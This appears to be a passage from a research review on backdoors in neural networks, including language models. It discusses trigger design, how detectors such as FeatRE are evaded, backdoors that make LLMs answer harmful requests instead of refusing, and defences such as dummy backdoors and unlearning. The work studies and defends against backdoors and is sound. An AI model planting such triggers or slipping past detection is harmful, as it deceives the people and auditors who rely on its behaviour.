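*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with harmless backdoors that switch the output to another language. It searches separately for features that detect the trigger and features that change the model's behaviour. A feature that detects the trigger can help an auditor flag suspicious inputs, but removing the behaviour requires a feature that helps to cause it. Ordinary probes may miss the part of the activations that carries a rare trigger, so a failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one.

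### The maximum trigger subset hypothesis

Cheng and colleagues hypothesized a rule for predicting how a network responds to several LOTUS triggers at once. For an airplane image from one partition, the rule starts with every subset of the triggers on it, including the full set, that training images from the same partition carried with a consistent label. It then removes any of these subsets that is contained in another, which leaves the maximum subsets. If the maximum subsets all had the same label in training, the rule predicts that label, and if their labels conflict, it makes no prediction.

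Suppose an airplane from partition 1 carries triggers 1 and 2. After ordinary poisoning, the training data for this partition include trigger 1 with the label "truck" but never trigger 2, so the network predicts "truck". Counter-examples with one wrong trigger add trigger 2 with the label "airplane", which conflicts with the label for trigger 1. The prediction is then uncertain, though Cheng and colleagues expect "truck" to be more likely. If training also includes the pair with the label "airplane", the pair replaces both single triggers on the list and the network predicts "airplane".

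The table compares the predictions with the activation tables of the three LOTUS models. The number in brackets is the percentage of airplanes that the model classified as trucks.

| Triggers on the airplane | No counter-examples | Counter-examples with one wrong trigger | Counter-examples with pairs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong trigger | Airplane (98) | Airplane (19) | Airplane (14) |
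| Several wrong triggers | Airplane (98) | Airplane (43) | Airplane (0) |
| Right trigger and wrong ones | Truck (98) | No prediction (92) | Airplane (0) |

The hypothesis fails badly for the model without counter-examples. That model's training data never had trigger 2 on partition 1, so the only entry on the list is the empty set, a plain airplane labeled "airplane". The model still output "truck" about 98% of the time in all 28 cells with only wrong triggers. Cheng and colleagues count the empty set in their discussion of counter-examples. If it were excluded, the hypothesis would make no prediction for these cells.

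The likely reason for the failure is that the hypothesis covers only training images from the airplane's own partition. The network was also trained on partition 2 images with trigger 2 and the label "truck", and airplanes in the two partitions have much in common. Cheng and colleagues make this point when they explain why ordinary poisoning spreads, but their hypothesis leaves it out.

Combinations of only wrong triggers are a sharper test of the hypothesis. When an airplane image carries such a combination, the maximum subsets are the individual wrong triggers, each with the label "airplane", whether or not training included pairs. The hypothesis therefore predicts that adding pairs makes no difference, but the success rate of these combinations fell from 43% to 0%. The network must have generalized from pairs on other partitions. For instance, training included triggers 1 and 2 together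 on partitions 1 and 2, and the network apparently generalized from those examples to partition 3.

Cheng and colleagues also use the hypothesis to prove that, after full training, only the right trigger by itself can work. The proof holds only if the hypothesis is true, and its step for sets of wrong triggers would apply equally to the model trained without pairs, where its result is wrong for many airplanes. The conclusion is also not quite right, because single wrong triggers still worked 14% of the time, even though training had included these cases with the label "airplane". Sets of three or four triggers never worked, although training had not included them.

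### Counting patches and recognising airplanes

The leaks make more sense if the network learned two rules, an easy one that counts the patches and a harder one that matches a single patch to the airplane. This is an inference from the success rates. Cheng and colleagues did not look for either rule inside the network.

A short calculation shows why matching is harder than recognising. Suppose the network gave each trigger a number and each partition a number, and answered "truck" when their sum was above zero:

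score(trigger, partition) = a(trigger) + b(partition)

Whatever the numbers are, it follows that:

score(1, 1) + score(2, 2) = score(1, 2) + score(2, 1)

The attack needs both scores on the left to be above zero and both on the right to be below zero, which is impossible. A network that only added up the evidence would therefore fail even if it recognised every trigger and partition perfectly. It also needs a feature that represents whether the trigger matches the partition.

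Recognising the partition is probably harder for the network than recognising the trigger. The networks that Schneider and colleagues trained could tell about 2,000 patches apart when each had its own target class, and LOTUS uses only four patches. Leaks in LOTUS also became much more common when the partitions were harder to learn, even though the patches stayed the same.

At least a tenth of the airplanes must respond to more than one trigger in the fully trained model, so the network is not just putting some airplanes in the wrong partition. If it assigned each airplane to exactly one partition and never confused the triggers, each airplane would respond to exactly one trigger, and the success rates of the four triggers on any partition would add up to 100%. They actually add up to 140%, 134%, 136% and 125% on the four partitions.

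Each trigger may work on its own range of airplane images, with some overlap between ranges, or a few airplane images may be susceptible to any single patch. A list of the triggers that work on each image would distinguish these possibilities. Adding an unfamiliar patch next to the right trigger would test whether the network counts patches, because if it does, it should then classify the image as "airplane".

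### Plots and flat boundaries

Cheng and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the networks' internal features. This method maps high-dimensional points onto two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. In the plot for the model trained without pairs, airplane images with both the right trigger and a wrong one lie very close to those with the right trigger alone. In the fully trained model's plot, these combinations lie away from the target class.

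These plots agree with the success rates but add little to them. The model trained without pairs classified 92% of such combinations as trucks, so one would expect their features to resemble those of other images it classified as trucks. A probe might still tell the two groups apart, because points that overlap in a plot can be well separated in the full set of coordinates. A wide gap isn't conclusive either, since t-SNE does not preserve distances between groups.

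The detector FeatRE found two backdoors that other searches missed. According to Cheng and colleagues, it relies on existing backdoors being linearly separable inside the network, meaning that a flat boundary can divide activations with the trigger from activations without it. They say that LOTUS escaped detection because it breaks this assumption, but they don't report measuring separability directly.

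In the last layer, the assumption can hardly be false. A ResNet18 computes each class score as a weighted sum of the final activations h plus a constant, so it prefers "truck" to "airplane" when:

(truck weights − airplane weights) · h + (truck constant − airplane constant) > 0

This inequality describes a flat boundary. More than 90% of the airplanes with the right trigger were on the truck side, and the model's high clean accuracy suggests that few airplanes without a trigger were. LOTUS could still break the assumption in earlier layers. Alternatively, FeatRE may have failed simply because it had to find one pattern that works on a mixture of partitions, and no planted trigger does.

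Abad and colleagues give a geometric explanation of alternative triggers. A network compresses images into a smaller set of features, so many different patterns can push those features in the same direction. They found that the average feature shift caused by a planted trigger strongly raises the target class's score and barely changes the other classes' scores.

Any working trigger should raise that score, so the direction of the shift is better evidence about the output than about whether the network can tell the patterns apart.

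### Layers and weights in the code model

In the July 2026 preprint on Python code, comment triggers were much more specific than structural ones, with a TSI of 268 against 1.25. The researchers looked for a corresponding difference in the adapter, first by comparing its weights after poisoning with those of an adapter trained on clean code.

For the comments, most of the largest differences were in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. For the structural triggers, the 20 largest were all in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. However, levels 18, 17, 15, 16 and 14 of the network changed most for both, in that order. These measurements compare comments as a group with structural triggers as a group, so they can't show whether the model stores one comment separately from another.

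In an ablation test, the researchers switched off the feed-forward output of each of the 20 layers in turn. They called a layer causal for a trigger if this lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points. The three comments had 11, 13 and 11 causal layers, and these sets differed mainly in the middle of the network. The five structural triggers had between 8 and 19 causal layers, and these sets overlapped heavily. The researchers conclude that the model learned a separate association for each comment and a diffuse one for the structural triggers.

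The amount of overlap between two triggers' causal layers means little without a comparison to chance. Random sets of 11 and 13 layers out of 20 would share about seven, so they too would look partly distinct. If one trigger has 19 causal layers, at most one of any other trigger's causal layers can fall outside that set.

The threshold is also harder to reach for triggers that work less often. The researchers used 40 prompts per trigger, so a layer counted as causal if switching it off stopped at least three payloads. A structural trigger that normally worked on seven prompts had to lose almost half its successes, while a comment that worked on most of the 40 needed to lose only a small share. The two structural triggers with the highest starting rates, 52.5% and 35%, also had the most causal layers, 19 and 14.

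Switching off the first layer stopped all three comment payloads, but perhaps only because the model could no longer write coherent code. The test also left the attention outputs in place, although the comments had changed the weights most there.

Another experiment in the preprint gives better evidence that the comments are partly separate. After the researchers reset the five most changed of the adapter's 80 weight groups, the security comment worked 50% of the time and the type-checking comment 65%, but the performance comment still worked 87.5% of the time. When they instead removed the whole adapter from one layer after another, the performance comment failed first, dropping below 5% after they removed the adapter from layer 18 alone. The type-checking comment took three layers to fail and the security comment four. Since the performance comment survived the reset best but failed first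 when layers were removed, the three comments can't all depend on the same weights to the same degree.

The researchers also applied singular value decomposition to the difference between the poisoned and clean adapters. This method breaks a matrix into directions and measures how much each contributes. If a backdoor used only a few directions, a defender could delete those and keep the rest of the adapter. The difference has at most 32 directions per weight group. In layers 17 and 18, the largest direction accounted for roughly 6% to 10% of the squared size of the difference, and it took 25 or 26 directions to account for 90%. If all 32 contributed equally, each would account for 3.1%, and it would take 29 to pass 90%.

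Deleting up to 16 of the largest directions from any one group did not measurably change the success rate. The researchers conclude that the backdoor spreads across many directions within each group. That may be true, but two clean adapters trained on slightly different data would presumably also differ in many directions. Comparing two such adapters would show how much of the difference is related to the backdoor. Each deletion also left the other 79 groups intact, and these might have been enough to keep the triggers working.

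Sivapiromrat and colleagues found a different location for their triggers. In the LLaMA model trained on "James Bond" and close names, they reset some layers to their original weights and retrained those layers on clean data. Retraining all the feed-forward layers lowered the average success rate from 90.29% to 26.81%, not far above the ordinary error rate of about 20%. Retraining only the word embeddings lowered it to 86.61%.

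They conclude that the model stores the backdoor mainly in the feed-forward layers. The comparison doesn't include a model with only the attention layers retrained, so it doesn't establish how much those layers contribute. The success rates are also averaged over all the triggers, so they can't show whether different triggers rely on different weights within the feed-forward layers.

### Similar changes from different triggers

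To compare two triggers directly, researchers can measure the change each one causes in the activations. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, did this for language models with pairs of triggers that make the model answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. For each trigger t and each layer, they calculated:

change(t) = average over requests of (activations with t − activations without t)

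They then compared the changes for the two triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The triggers were two inserted strings, two writing styles and two sentence structures. From the middle layers onwards, similarities were 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types.

Iwahana and colleagues regard this as suggestive evidence that the backdoors use the same internal mechanism. They add that some of the similarity may come from similar outputs. This seems likely, because the later layers have to produce the same kind of answer for both triggers.

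Two triggers can still be told apart inside the network even when the changes they cause have a similarity of 0.8. If one change has a length of 1, the part of it at right angles to the other has a length of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A probe could use that part to distinguish the triggers, provided it varies little from one request to the next.

The success rates in the same experiments also show some separation in the output. Iwahana and colleagues tested the string "BadMagic" on models that had not yet learned it as a trigger. In a Llama model whose backdoor used a long random string, "BadMagic" worked on 33.33% of requests, compared with 5.05% without any trigger. It worked on only 9.09% of requests in the Llama model triggered by a writing style (2.02% without any trigger) and 5.05% in the one triggered by a sentence structure (3.03% without). Evidently, the first model had learned to respond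 somewhat to strange strings in general, while the other two had learned something narrower or just different.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) compares backdoors using sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It selects the most relevant features for each of three backdoors and keeps those that appear for at least two. This makes sense for finding a common mechanism, but it discards the features that belong to only one backdoor, which are most likely to show how the model tells backdoors apart.

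### Removing one backdoor and losing others

If two backdoors depend on the same part of a model, removing one should weaken the other. Iwahana and colleagues based a defence on this idea. The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain that trigger.

They tested three models, each with three types of unknown trigger. The unknown trigger worked between 54.55% and 92.93% of the time beforehand, and at most 7.07% of the time after the defender removed the dummy. Training a Llama model on ordinary refusals was much less effective, and the three types of trigger still worked 57.58%, 87.88% and 24.24% of the time.

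The treated models also refused almost all harmful requests without a trigger, so the training may have made them more cautious in general. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because removing the dummy also worked on a second task, where refusing more harmful requests would not prevent the backdoor behavior. In that task, the backdoor made a Mistral model begin its answers to harmless requests with a fixed insult. In models trained on both backdoors together, removing the dummy reduced the unknown trigger's success rate from at least 93.5% to 2% or less.

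However, the dummy has to share the unknown backdoor's goal. A dummy for the insult task did not reliably remove a backdoor for answering harmful requests. This suggests that the backdoors share something closer to the behaviour than to the trigger.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models from three families. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Depending on the backdoor, it made the model switch to French or German, describe something positive or negative, write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", or use only capitals or only lowercase letters. The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after that backdoor's trigger.

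In Llama 3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing "BOB" left it almost unchanged. Training on text without triggers did not suppress the French backdoor, so further training alone does not explain the effect. In every model, the two fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of other types of backdoor. In Gaperon-8B, which had learned its two language triggers during its original training, removing either one also removed the other.

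Each of these triggers produces its own behaviour, so they must be separable inside the model as well as in its output. They may still not be independent, because a model can use one feature to detect several triggers and other features to determine the response. Training the model to ignore one trigger can therefore disable another.

To explain which removals carry over, Bouger and colleagues compared the changes inside the model. On inputs with the French trigger, for example, they measured how much each attention head and feed-forward layer changed when they removed the French backdoor, and how much it changed when they removed another. The distance between two removals i and j is:

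distance(i, j) = sum over components c of |average change in c after i − average change in c after j|

The remaining success rate tended to be lower when the distance was smaller. The average rank correlation was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the four Llama and Qwen models and 0.721 in Gaperon-8B. The success rate typically stayed high until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply.

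The correlation doesn't establish that similar changes cause the transfer. If removing the German backdoor also disables the French trigger, the model continues in English after that trigger, just as it does when the researchers remove the French backdoor. Similar outputs would make the activations more similar, so the small distance could result from the transfer. The measure also records only how much each component changes, so two removals could change every component by the same amount in different directions and still have a distance of zero.

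Bouger and colleagues point out that the model may instead have learned to ignore any sequence of three rare words, since all their triggers have that form. This can't explain the results of Iwahana and colleagues, whose dummy string also removed backdoors triggered by a writing style or a sentence structure. Those backdoors had the same goal but different kinds of trigger, whereas Bouger and colleagues planted backdoors with different goals but the same kind of trigger. Removal might therefore carry over from one backdoor to another through whatever the model uses either to recognise triggers or to produce the behaviour.

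Unlearning one trigger does not necessarily remove others, even if they have the same shape and target class. Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers, all white squares, in an image classifier, and the first round of unlearning removed only one.
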